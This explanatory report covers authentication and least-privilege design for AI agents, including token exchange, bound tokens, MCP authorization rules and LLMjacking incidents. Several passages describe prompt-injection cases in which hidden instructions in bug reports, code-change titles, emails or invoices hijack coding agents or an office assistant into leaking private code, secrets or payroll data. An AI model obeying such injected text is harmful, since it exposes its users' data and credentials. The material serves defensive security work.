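3. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. The assistant puts it in the request header, where the API key used to go, and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

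The developer who copied a key into a public code folder would now have no long-lived key to copy. A stolen token can't be used to get another one, because the assistant has to present a new statement from Google each time. OpenAI runs a similar exchange and doesn't issue refresh tokens either.

A company that runs its own machines needs another way to prove the identity of its programs. One option is SPIFFE, a standard that gives each program an ID inside a signed document. According to Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager*, the document can be either a token or a certificate, which is a file that ties a name to a public key. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept the token form.

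Anthropic warns that the arrangement is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the statements. An intruder with enough control of Halden's Google account could start a new machine, attach the assistant's service account to it and obtain Claude tokens. A loosely written rule is another risk. OpenAI lets customers end a value with a wildcard, so a rule meant for one code project could admit every project whose name begins the same way.

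The platform may also confirm the identity of a whole machine when the company means to admit only one program on it. OpenAI gives the example of Oracle's cloud, where programs on the same machine can share its identity, so a rule that accepts the machine accepts all of them. Malware on Halden's server could likewise request a statement from the metadata server and receive the same one as the assistant.

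Companies can also think they have stopped using keys when they haven't. Anthropic's software checks for an API key before it tries the exchange, so if someone leaves the old key in the machine's settings, every request keeps using it without warning. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead gives priority to workload identity whenever the settings for it are present.

### What a shorter life is worth

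The token from such an exchange is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Anthropic lets the customer choose a lifetime between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with a default of one hour, but caps it at about twice the time left on the platform's statement. OpenAI's tokens last at most an hour and expire no later than the statement, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*.

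Suppose a thief uses Halden's access to make 1,000 calls a minute, and each call costs $2. Halden loses $2,000 a minute. If the thief has an API key and Halden takes eight hours to notice and revoke it, the bill is:

- 480 minutes × $2,000 = $960,000

If the thief has copied a token that lasts 15 minutes, the most it can cost is:

- 15 minutes × $2,000 = $30,000

The loss would average half that if the thief took the token at a random point in its lifetime. A one-hour token could cost $120,000. A 24-hour token would be no better than the key in this example, because it would still work when Halden noticed the theft.

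These prices are invented, and they come to more than 60 times the spending rate that Sysdig considered the worst case in May 2024. But the comparison between the key and the token holds at any price, because eight hours is 32 times as long as 15 minutes. The token also expires whether or not anyone at Halden notices the theft.

Halden could also limit the loss from a stolen key by capping its spending. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced monthly caps that block further requests once an account reaches its limit, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). A $50,000 cap would hold the loss to roughly that amount whatever kind of credential was stolen, but reaching it would also cut off Halden's own assistant for the rest of the month unless someone raised the limit.

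A short token lifetime does much less to protect data. The thief who used Drift's token copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a token that expired after 15 minutes would still have allowed enough time for the theft.

### Binding a token to a private key

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key held by its rightful user. Of the two main standards for this, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) adds a signature to each request, while mutual TLS uses one made when the connection opens.

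With DPoP, Halden's assistant creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests an access token, it sends the public key and a statement signed with the private key to show that it holds both. The server then issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key, which is a short string calculated from that key.

For every later call, the assistant signs a new statement, called a proof, and sends it with the token. The proof contains the address the assistant is calling, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that these details match the request. It also checks that the signing key matches the key's fingerprint stored in the token.

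A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid proof. If the thief signs with a different key, that key's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the token. If the thief sends Halden's public key instead, the signature check fails because only Halden's private key can produce a matching signature.

The thief might also have copied an old proof, perhaps from a log, but it would work only for a short time and only for the same address and type of request. A service that remembers the identifiers it has seen can reject even immediate reuse. Without this check, a thief might reuse a proof to send the model a different question, because the proof does not cover the body of the request. An intruder with a few minutes on Halden's machine could also sign many proofs with future times and take them away to use later. A service can prevent this by issuing a random value that the next proof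 must include.

The other standard is *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues. In TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and signs a summary of the opening messages to prove that it holds the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of the caller's certificate, and the service checks that the fingerprint matches the certificate on the connection. Someone who steals the token can copy the certificate, which is not secret, but can't make the signature without the private key.

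In Halden's case, a bound token copied without its private key would do no harm. *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), an article by WorkOS, which sells login software, says such tokens make theft "a non-event". That is fair if the thief has only the token, but if the private key is in an ordinary file on the same machine, the thief may copy that too.

Halden can prevent this by keeping the private key in a security chip that signs data without ever releasing the key. An intruder on the machine can still use the chip to sign data, obtain new tokens and send requests from there. Eight hours of that would again cost $960,000. But the intruder has to stay on the machine, so Halden's staff have more chance of noticing and can end the theft by disconnecting it. The chip does not help if an attacker takes control of the assistant through a prompt injection in an email, because the assistant would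 then sign the attacker's requests itself.

### A passkey for agents

Ganesan, an independent researcher, tries to deal with both the intruder and the hijacked agent. The paper, from November 2026, starts with five cases:

- In 2025, a malicious bug report in a public GitHub project made a coding agent read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every project the user could reach.
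- In 2026, instructions in the title of a proposed code change hijacked several agents that ran in automated build systems. They leaked the secrets stored there.
- In a group of attacks from 2025 and 2026, text and settings files inside code projects got past coding agents' own safeguards, and in some cases took tokens.
- Malicious versions of a programming tool called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025, using AI tools already installed there to search for them.
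- A worm called Shai-Hulud stole the tokens that programmers use to publish software, and added itself to the packages its victims maintained.

Ganesan finds four recurring faults. The agent and everything near it can read the credentials, and a thief can use them from anywhere. The safeguards run inside the agent, so text that takes over the agent can switch them off. The credentials permit too much for too long. And the services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's, or identify who approved them.

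The proposed design, the Agent Authenticator, is a separate program that holds the keys in secure hardware, outside the agent's account on the computer. It creates a different key for each service. Before the agent can use a key, a named person must sign a "mandate" with an ordinary passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when the permission ends.

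To make a call, the agent requests an action, but the software running the agent supplies the address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey. A hijacked model therefore can't get a signature for one site by naming another. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the address, the action, a fresh challenge from the service and a counter that goes up each time. If the counter in a later request hasn't gone up, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it. Otherwise, it returns a short-lived token bound by DPoP.

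For actions that the mandate marks as risky, such as publishing software, the authenticator also sends the details to the person's phone for approval. The agent can't reuse that approval for another action. Using the phone keeps the second factor separate from the agent's machine. Because only risky actions need this step, the person doesn't have to approve routine calls.

The authenticator also records each action it signs or refuses, and links the records so that anyone can detect a missing one. An administrator could stop the authenticator, but this would leave a visible gap in the records.

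Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so the evaluation consists of reasoning about the five cases. Ganesan concludes that the design would have blocked the build-system attack, the Nx theft and the worm, and contained the other two. This is weak evidence because Ganesan chose the cases to illustrate the faults the design is meant to fix. Testing the design on incidents chosen by someone else, or attacking a working version, would be more informative.

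The verdict on Nx is also open to question. The design leaves no credentials on disk for malware to collect, which would have stopped the theft as it was carried out. But that malware ran the developers' own AI tools, and similar malware might start the official agent in the normal way and have it act within its mandate, without stealing a key. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched, but it might have launched this agent.

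Ganesan acknowledges that although secure hardware can stop someone copying a key, most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator has to rely on ordinary software to check, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat that check. The analysis excludes such intruders and people who knowingly approve something harmful.

Services would also have to accept the new signatures. The design builds on existing standards to make that easier, and can fetch old-style tokens for services that don't accept them. It keeps those tokens away from the model, but anyone who obtains one can still use it.

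### Which providers accept what

A company can now call most of the best-known models without a stored API key. OpenAI introduced workload identity on 26 May 2026, three weeks before Anthropic made its version generally available. Google Cloud's *Migrate from Gemini on Google AI to Vertex AI* states that Google Cloud customers need no API key for Google's models, because the platform checks the permissions of the user or service account. Developers who use Google's simpler Gemini service still need a key. OpenRouter, an AI gateway that routes requests to models from several companies, also accepts workload identity.

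Bound tokens are much rarer. Anthropic's exchange returns an ordinary bearer token. OpenAI comes closer with mutual TLS, which it made generally available in August 2026. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that once a customer turns this on, each request needs an accepted certificate in addition to the usual key or token. xAI has a similar option on top of its API keys, but its *mTLS Authentication* describes it as an enterprise feature that customers have to request.

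OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately. *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* states that the token "isn't certificate-bound" and doesn't use DPoP. Suppose Halden gives one certificate to its office assistant and another to a program that writes invoices. A stranger who copies the assistant's token can't use it, because the stranger has neither private key. But an intruder who copies the token and controls the invoice program might be able to use it with that program's certificate, unless Halden has set rules to keep the two programs' access separate.

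For many companies, it may matter more that the certificate check also works with existing API keys. If Halden switched it on, a key that had leaked years ago would stop working for anyone without a certificate. The weak point would then be the certificate's private key. OpenAI's sample code reads this key from a file, although its Java library can also use one held in hardware. If a thief copied the file, revoking the certificate would not help, because OpenAI doesn't check lists of revoked certificates. Halden would have to change its rules or replace the certificate authority that OpenAI trusts.

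### Why the old keys are still there

A developer can create an API key, which is a single string, and start work within a minute. Workload identity requires an administrator to set up the identity provider, the service account and the rule, and someone has to understand how they fit together. This effort is very useful to a company with many programs, because the logs show which program made each call, but it does little for someone trying out an idea.

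A developer's laptop also has no cloud platform to confirm its identity. Anthropic offers a login command that replaces the key while the developer is working at the machine, but it doesn't help with a script that has to run on the laptop overnight.

The keyless systems also have gaps. OpenAI doesn't accept its new tokens for administrative functions, which still need an admin API key, and it accepts statements only from identity providers it has documented. Anthropic's version also covers administration and works with any provider that follows the usual standard.

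Both companies let customers keep their API keys alongside the new system. Anthropic presents this as a way to move one program at a time. That is sensible, because switching off every key at once would break working software, but it also means that nobody has to finish the move. In September 2026, OpenAI let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys, and then let them ban new keys altogether. OpenAI notes that the ban doesn't affect existing keys, so a forgotten key from 2023 can still work.

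## Why agents' permissions are hard to narrow, and what has been tried since 2025

Better credentials make it harder for a stranger to use an agent's access, but they do not reduce that access. Whoever gains control of Halden's assistant can still do anything its permissions allow. Security engineers therefore also try to apply least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access its task needs.

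The rule is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary program. If Halden had a script that added up the week's invoices every Friday, an administrator could read the script, see which records it opens and allow access only to those. The assistant's tasks aren't written down in advance. Ines types a request in ordinary language, and the model works out the steps as it runs.

### Sixty invoices out of 40,000 documents

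Suppose Ines asks the assistant to summarise this week's invoices. There are 60 of them, but Halden's accounting system holds 40,000 documents, including contracts, payroll records and several years of invoices. The system offers outside programs two scopes, one for reading documents and one for reading and changing them. Even the read-only scope would let the assistant read all 40,000 documents.

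Halden's administrator chose that scope months earlier and could not have known what Ines would ask. A permission limited to invoices would have failed as soon as she wanted a late-paying customer's contract. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how a company can set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

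Some credentials, such as API keys, can't be narrowed much. Google lets customers restrict a key to chosen services, but that restriction couldn't separate access to this week's invoices from access to the payroll. A later NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, overstates the problem by describing API keys as giving broad access with no means of setting finer limits. The post also warns that agents make excess permission more dangerous. A script usually leaves excess access unused, whereas an agent with a broad instruction may try several routes to its goal and use data or tools that nobody expected.

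In 2025, a malicious bug report made a coding agent publish its user's private projects. The attack depended on this kind of excess permission. Ganesan expects that limiting the agent's permission to particular projects would have contained the damage. That seems right, although someone would have had to list those projects before the agent started work.

### Whose rights the assistant should have

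Everyone in the office uses Halden's assistant, but they have different access rights. If Halden gave the assistant an account that can read everything any employee might need, it could become a confused deputy for its own users. Tom, a warehouse clerk who can't open the payroll records, could ask it what Ines earns, and it could look up the answer for him.

Halden could instead give the assistant all the rights of whoever is asking. Tom would no longer get the payroll, but when Ines asked for a summary, the assistant would also be able to approve refunds because she can, which Halden may never have wanted software to do.

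A safer rule is that the assistant should have at most the overlap between its own rights and the user's:

- The assistant may read invoices, contracts and payroll records.
- Ines may read invoices and contracts, and approve refunds.
- When the assistant acts for Ines, it may read invoices and contracts.

The overlap is an upper limit. This particular request needs only the 60 invoices.

Other people may also see the answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the users who will receive its output. If the assistant posts the summary in a chat channel with five members, it should use only documents that all five may read.

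Even that may not be enough, because a permission attached to each document doesn't cover what someone can work out from reading several together. Each of Halden's invoices might be harmless by itself, but a summary of all of them could reveal which customer gets the biggest discount. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources.

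### A token for Ines and the assistant together

The accounting system must identify both the user and the agent to limit access to the permissions they share, but often it can identify only one. According to South, services commonly log an agent's call the same way as an action by the user, so nobody can later tell which of them did it.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard known as RFC 8693, define a way to swap one token for another that supports both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Ines, and the assistant looks exactly like her. With delegation, it identifies Ines as the person whose authority is in use and the assistant as the "actor" using it. For the invoice request, delegation could work as follows:

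1. The assistant sends two credentials to Halden's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. One represents Ines and the other represents the assistant.
2. The server checks both, and checks that Halden's rules allow the assistant to act for her.
3. It returns a new token that identifies both of them and can have a narrower scope than the token the assistant sent for Ines.

The accounting system can now look up both sets of rights and record both names, but the token doesn't force it to. If the system is written to check only the user's name, the assistant will get all of Ines's rights, just as it would have under impersonation.

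Delegation becomes harder when an agent passes work to another agent. Suppose the assistant uses a second agent to read scanned invoices. The second agent should get less access than the first, and the accounting system should be able to trace the second agent's authority back to Ines. South describes two ways to narrow permissions along such a chain. In the first, each agent asks the authorisation server for a token with narrower permissions, which leaves Halden in control but adds a delay at every step. The second uses token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the server.

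The second method is faster, but if Ines withdraws the assistant's permission, there may be no immediate way to cancel the narrower tokens it has already passed on. South suggests limiting the number of times a token can be used. A token good for 60 reads would stop working after 60 even if the cancellation never arrived, though the accounting system would have to count them.

Engineers have not yet agreed on how to record a delegation chain. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards have a field for the actor but no consistent way of using it across different kinds of token. In June, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that there were also no shared rules for preserving and checking the chain as one token replaces another. They propose six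 formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see. Halden can make delegation work between systems it controls, but it can't assume that a supplier's system will interpret the tokens the same way.

### One action, at one service

Token exchange can narrow a token's scope, but not below "read documents" if that is the only scope the accounting system offers. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a program describe the access it wants in several fields instead of choosing from a fixed list. For Ines's request, the fields could specify the action (reading), the type of document (invoices) and the dates (30 November to 4 December). A token issued on those terms would not give access to payroll records or last month's invoices.

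The accounting system has to interpret and enforce those fields, so its maker must do most of the work. Someone must also decide what to put in them. If the model fills them in after reading an injected email, it may request far more than Ines wanted. Halden could have the software show her the request for approval before the model reads any documents. That would be practical for one summary but unworkable for another of South's examples, an advertising agent that turns one instruction to reallocate a budget into hundreds of calls within seconds.

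Resource Indicators (RFC 8707), another OAuth extension, limits where a token works. Suppose Halden also connects the assistant to a currency converter run by a company it knows little about. If the assistant's token worked everywhere, the converter's owner could present the token it received to the accounting system. With this extension, the assistant names a service when it requests a token, and the authorisation server writes that service into the token as its "audience". The accounting system then rejects the converter's token because it was issued for a different service.

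An audience restriction limits which systems accept a token, but a thief who copies a token for the accounting system can still use it there. Binding the token to a private key limits who can use it, and the two protections can be combined.

### How the MCP rules changed

Halden's assistant reaches the accounting system through an MCP server. MCP's designers have revised its rules three times since they added OAuth in March 2025. Much of the authorisation work has concerned which tokens a server may accept and who may issue them.

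Under the March rules, each MCP server had to log users in and issue tokens. The June 2025 revision moved both tasks to a separate authorisation server, as explained by Parecki (2025), who helps write OAuth standards. Halden could then use its existing login system instead of having to trust the author of every tool to build a safe one.

The June revision also required clients (programs such as the assistant) to specify which server each token is for. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), this was meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. MCP servers must reject any token that was not issued for them.

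The same revision forbids an MCP server from passing the token it receives to another service. For example, an accounting MCP server could conveniently reuse the assistant's token to call the accounting system, but that system would then have to accept tokens meant for a different service, which removes the protection that the audience provides. The accounting system might also treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, or treat the request as the server's own. Model Context Protocol identifies this practice as a way of creating a confused deputy.

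The MCP server must therefore get a separate token from the authorisation server that the accounting system trusts. South observed in October 2025, however, that MCP had not fully standardised how a server proves its identity to the service behind it, and that developers often built their own arrangements. A developer could obey the ban by giving the MCP server one powerful account for all its users. The assistant's token would then correctly identify Ines, but the accounting system would receive only the powerful account's identity and couldn't apply the overlap. Exchanging the token for a new one that also identifies her would avoid this, if the accounting system supports it.

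In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added a way to request permissions step by step. The assistant can start with permission to read invoices and ask for contracts only when Ines needs one, which is closer to least privilege than requesting everything on the first day. However, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July 2026 rules advise clients to keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more. This saves Ines from approving the same thing twice, but permissions tend to build up. After a few months of varied requests, the assistant could have nearly all the access that the step-by-step method was meant to avoid, unless someone resets its permissions.

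Several of the authorisation changes in the July 2026 revision are meant to stop an assistant from confusing one authorisation server with another. An assistant connected to many MCP servers may use several authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code or token that a legitimate one had issued. Clients must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it, and in a future version they will be expected to reject responses that omit it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must also keep each authorisation server's credentials separate and never present them to another.

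The designers also began to retire dynamic client registration, which let any program register itself with an authorisation server. South had criticised it for creating large numbers of clients that nobody could trace to an accountable person or company. The replacement identifies each client by a web address where its owner publishes a description of the program. An attacker could still give a program a name like that of Halden's assistant, but could not publish its description at Halden's address. The check is weaker for programs that run on a user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the description cannot by itself stop one local program from posing as another. The old method remains available for at least a year.

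Developers did not have to apply these rules, because authorisation was optional in the June 2025 specification. Servers running on the user's own machine were meant to take credentials from their environment, as most of the servers that used keys in the Astrix survey did. Restricting a token to one service also depends on the authorisation server, which may not support it.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

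A company that used all these standards would still have to translate what Ines wants into permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a method for doing this with three tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a third, signed by the user, links the first two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. Tobin South was also the lead author of the OpenID Foundation's paper.

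South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting its resources, meaning the files, tools and services it can use. A task limit such as "summarise the invoices" is easy for a person to understand but hard for ordinary software to enforce, since no simple test shows whether opening a particular contract is part of summarising. Any file system can enforce a resource limit such as "read only the files in this folder". The researchers recommend building security on resource limits and treating plain-language instructions as a convenience, because models interpret phrases such as "sensitive data" differently in different contexts.

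One method uses a language model to turn a user's written instructions into access rules. For example, a user might write that the agent can use the folders for a certain project but not the financial ones. The model produces a list of permitted and forbidden folders, the user corrects and approves it, and ordinary software then enforces it. Even if an attacker later tricks the agent, it can't open a folder that the list doesn't permit.

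The weak point is the user's review. If the model wrongly includes a folder called "Q4 misc" that contains salary data, Ines has to recognise the problem from the folder's name. People are likely to notice when a folder they need is missing, because the assistant will fail, but an extra one causes no trouble until someone exploits it. South and colleagues left the reliability of the translation to future work, so they argue for the design without showing that users can operate it safely.

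### A new kind of identity, or better use of the old standards

There is wide agreement that an agent shouldn't just use a person's password or account. NIST wants companies to treat agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates them. Enterprise Security Tech reports similar guidance that every agent should have a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges. People disagree about whether existing standards can provide this.

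Tabata argues that the July 2026 MCP changes apply ideas companies have used for years, and that agents do not require a fundamentally new model of identity and access management. NIST leans towards the same view. In its February draft, it lists standards it might apply, nearly all of them older than the current agents. In a later post, it calls established practice the foundation for future protocols but accepts that the standards need to evolve.

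The OpenID Foundation is less confident. *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), its announcement of South's paper, agrees that current standards can secure an assistant that uses several tools inside one company. But it argues that agents that create other agents, work across organisations and make thousands of decisions a day will require "a fundamental rethinking of identity and authorization".

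South argues, in part, that workload identity shows which program is calling but not how it is likely to behave. South therefore wants an agent's identity to include details such as its model and version, so that a service could, for example, refuse a model with a known weakness. But the service would need a reason to trust those details. If the agent's operator can write anything in the version field, that field is no more reliable than the name a web crawler gives itself.

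The other part concerns boundaries between companies. SPIFFE, the standard that gives each program a signed ID, relies on knowing and controlling the machines the program runs on. Halden knows and controls its own servers, but a customer's accounting system cannot inspect them. South considers several remedies, including agreements between companies to trust each other's identity systems and agents that hold their own portable credentials.

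Much of the disagreement comes from considering different cases. Booth and colleagues planned to focus on agents inside companies and set aside outside agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. Existing standards work best inside companies, and even the OpenID Foundation thinks they are good enough for simple agents there. For Halden's assistant, the more pressing problem is that its accounting software may not support those standards. The case for something new is stronger if the assistant has to negotiate with a customer's agent that neither company's login system recognises.

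Ganesan takes a position between the two. He argues that no existing mechanism fixes all the faults he found in agents' credentials. But he builds his own design from existing standards, because he expects services to reject anything that requires an entirely new protocol.

NIST has not yet produced practical instructions. Its draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November 2026 talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft. The agency plans to build a demonstration. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

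### Limits on the model key

The key for calling the model is easier to narrow. Halden knows which program will use it, which model that program calls and roughly how much a normal month costs, so it can set tight limits that seldom block normal use.

Halden can start by giving each application its own key. If the office assistant and the invoice program shared a key, it couldn't tell from the usage records which copy had leaked, and cancelling the key would stop both programs. Service-account keys at Anthropic and Google work for this, as do separate projects at OpenAI.

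Halden can also switch off whatever a program doesn't use. Restricting which Google services a key can reach is especially useful for keys created through Firebase, because they start out with broad access. On Amazon's service, customers once had to request access to each model, but since October 2025 most have been available by default, so Halden would have to block the ones it doesn't use. The block helps only if the assistant's credential can't lift it, because otherwise someone who stole the credential could do so. In 2024, Sysdig saw attackers use stolen credentials to turn on new models.

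Spending limits come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. An alert sends a message when spending passes a certain amount, while a hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests. Suppose a thief starts using Halden's key at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, at the rate in Sysdig's worst case of $46,080 a day, or $1,920 an hour. An alert goes out within the hour, but nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday:

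- 55 hours × $1,920 = $105,600

If a hard cap had $1,500 left for the month, the thief would use up roughly that amount in under 50 minutes, and the loss would end there. The assistant would also stop, so a thief could exhaust the cap just to cause disruption. A separate cap for each application would at least keep Halden's other programs running.

The main providers' controls limit different things. OpenAI's monthly caps limit spending directly. Amazon's quotas limit how much text an account can process each minute, which only slows a thief down. Anthropic and Google can restrict a key to certain network addresses, which stops most thieves before they spend anything. Anthropic also lets the customer choose an expiry date for each key, while OpenAI lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys. For a key used by one program on one server, an address restriction is probably the best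 first choice, with a hard spending cap in case a thief gets onto that server.

None of these limits would stop instructions injected through an email from making the assistant misuse Halden's customer records. The assistant would be calling its usual model from its usual address, and the extra request might cost a few cents.

### What a narrow permission cannot tell apart

Suppose one of the 60 invoices contains hidden instructions to email the payroll to an outside address. If the assistant's token can only read this week's invoices, the attack fails even if the assistant tries to follow them, because the token doesn't allow it to read the payroll or send mail.

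Narrowing permissions in this way reduces how much an attacker can get, though injection fools the model just as often. An attacker who controls an assistant with access to 60 documents instead of 40,000 can reach 0.15% as many. Unlike the success rates in AI companies' tests, this reduction doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's wording is.

Now suppose Ines asks the assistant to email each customer a summary of their invoices. It needs permission to read the invoices and send mail. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one invoice to send all the summaries to an address they control. This involves the same service, type of action and documents as the task Ines wanted. The token correctly names both her and the assistant, and the logs show an authorised agent sending invoice summaries on the day she asked for them.

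EchoLeak worked within such limits too, since Copilot used only files the employee was allowed to read. Ganesan acknowledges that his own design has the same weakness, because an attacker who controls what an agent reads can still misuse any service the agent's permission covers.

Halden could block the theft of the summaries by narrowing the permission again, so that each customer's summary could go only to the address on file for that customer. This resembles CaMeL's check on where data may go, and it has the same difficulty with new customers, because Ines would have to approve their addresses.

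But Ines can't approve every request. NIST points to approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of requests. In a flight plan, a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. Ines could check a plan for sending 60 summaries to 60 known addresses in a minute, but such a plan still wouldn't be possible for the overnight mail.

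## 2026: the trade in stolen model access and AI agents that search for keys

Narrow permissions help only if a system checks who is calling it, and some AI systems don't. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran honeypots that imitated carelessly configured AI servers. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced part of this traffic to a business that sold access to other people's models.

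The decoys copied common mistakes. A company can run a language model on its own hardware with free software such as Ollama, which answers any request unless someone puts a login in front of it. If the machine is reachable from the internet, strangers can use the model too. Attackers also looked for test systems with public addresses, MCP servers without access controls, and customer-service chatbots without usage limits.

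Cohen and Fogel divide the business into a scanner, a validator and a shop. The scanner was a network of automated programs that searched the internet for exposed AI servers. The validator tested those servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and judging the quality of the answers. The shop, called "The Unified LLM API Gateway", offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% off. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

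The link between the scanner and the other two is the weakest part of this account because it rests on timing. The validator's tests usually came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel accept that the shop may have run its own scanner or just watched publicly available scan results.

The 35,000 sessions also include activity from other attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. An exposed MCP server can be worth more than an exposed model because it may let a stranger read files or query a database directly. Cohen and Fogel believe this second group was preparing to move deeper into companies' networks, but the decoys recorded only the search. Aviatrix, a cloud networking company, describes similar probing in the same months. It reports more than 80,000 sessions aimed at misconfigured proxies that might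 forward a stranger's requests to paid models, though some of that activity looked like research.

Pillar calls Bizarre Bazaar the first publicly documented campaign of its kind with a complete commercial operation behind it. Storm-2139 had already used stolen keys to sell access at several levels of service in 2024. The shop Pillar describes got at least some of the access it sold from servers that required no key.

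### How an old identifier became a credential

Google customers had a different problem, because many had published their keys on purpose. For years, a developer who wanted a Google map on a web page put an API key in the page's code, where any visitor could read it. The key identified the project to bill, and for some services Google told developers they did not need to keep such keys secret. A stranger could copy a key and run up map charges, but the owner could limit the key to requests from one website.

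Google then let keys of the same type call Gemini. When someone enabled Gemini in a project, any existing key in that project could call it, unless the owner had restricted the key to particular services. Suppose Halden Freight put a map of its depots on its website in 2021, and an employee enabled Gemini in the same project in 2026. Anyone who had copied the key from the map page could now use Gemini at Halden's expense. The employee might not know that the key existed, and the developer who published it had followed Google's advice.

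In February 2026, Truffle Security, which makes software that finds leaked credentials, reported 2,863 live Google keys on public web pages that could call Gemini. That is more than 15 times the number of working OpenAI keys that Demir and colleagues found, although the two searches covered different sets of pages. The difference makes sense, since developers publish OpenAI keys only by mistake. Truffle established that the keys worked, but not that anyone had abused them.

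The best-known bill from that month was for $82,314, charged over roughly two days. The customer, a small company, reported that it normally spent about $180 a month. It is not publicly known how the thief got the company's Gemini key, so the bill can't be counted as a result of the change that Truffle described.

Another customer had set a spending cap, and the charges ran past it. A cap stops spending only after the provider has counted it, and a thief can spend a lot during a delay. In *Urgent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one contributor describes a project that usually cost $3 a month and ran up $4,897 in a day through a single key. The thief sent 1.65 million requests at 75 a second, which would take about six hours:

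- 1,650,000 requests ÷ 75 a second = 22,000 seconds, or 6.1 hours
- $4,897 ÷ 6.1 hours = about $800 an hour

If the count ran an hour late, a customer with a $50 cap would owe about $850. Another contributor reported losing $17,000 within hours. These reports come from the customers themselves, none of whom explained how the key leaked.

Google first told Truffle that the keys were behaving as intended, then reclassified the problem as a bug. It also began blocking leaked keys from accessing Gemini. For a more complete fix, Google decided that Gemini would reject the old type of key from September 2026, so a key published as an identifier would no longer give access to the model. The newer keys can still leak, but nobody has told developers that these keys are safe to publish.

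### The cases Google handled in 2026

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on break-ins that its incident-response firm, Mandiant, investigated that year. The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport organisations in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access.

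In 2024, Sysdig estimated from price lists that stolen access could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Google's figure is for charges that thieves actually ran up. But companies call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to a typical theft. The reporting also doesn't include how much of the money the victims eventually had to pay.

According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), most intruders got in with leaked or stolen cloud credentials, including service account keys, GitHub access tokens and the tokens that keep a person logged in to a website. Other thieves found model keys in public code. One intruder used a stolen GitHub token to read a company's private code, then apparently exploited a flaw in a web application running on the company's cloud. Another took over an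 employee's cloud credentials and used software to create new access keys, which worked without a second factor.

Google places a milder abuse at the other end of the range, in which someone persuades a company's customer-support chatbot to write code for them. The company also pays for these answers. But the chatbot limits what the person can do, while an intruder with a cloud credential can reach the models directly.

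*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never used, and the victim was billed for them. A company with no AI projects may be a good target because nobody there is watching for AI charges. Google now advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident.

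*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60* (Antipov, 2026) reports that before using a key heavily, thieves tested it with requests for the shortest possible answer. These requests cost almost nothing and cause no visible jump in use. The thieves Sysdig watched in 2024 tested keys with a deliberately faulty request. The newer test looks more like an ordinary call, so a company searching its logs for odd errors would miss it.

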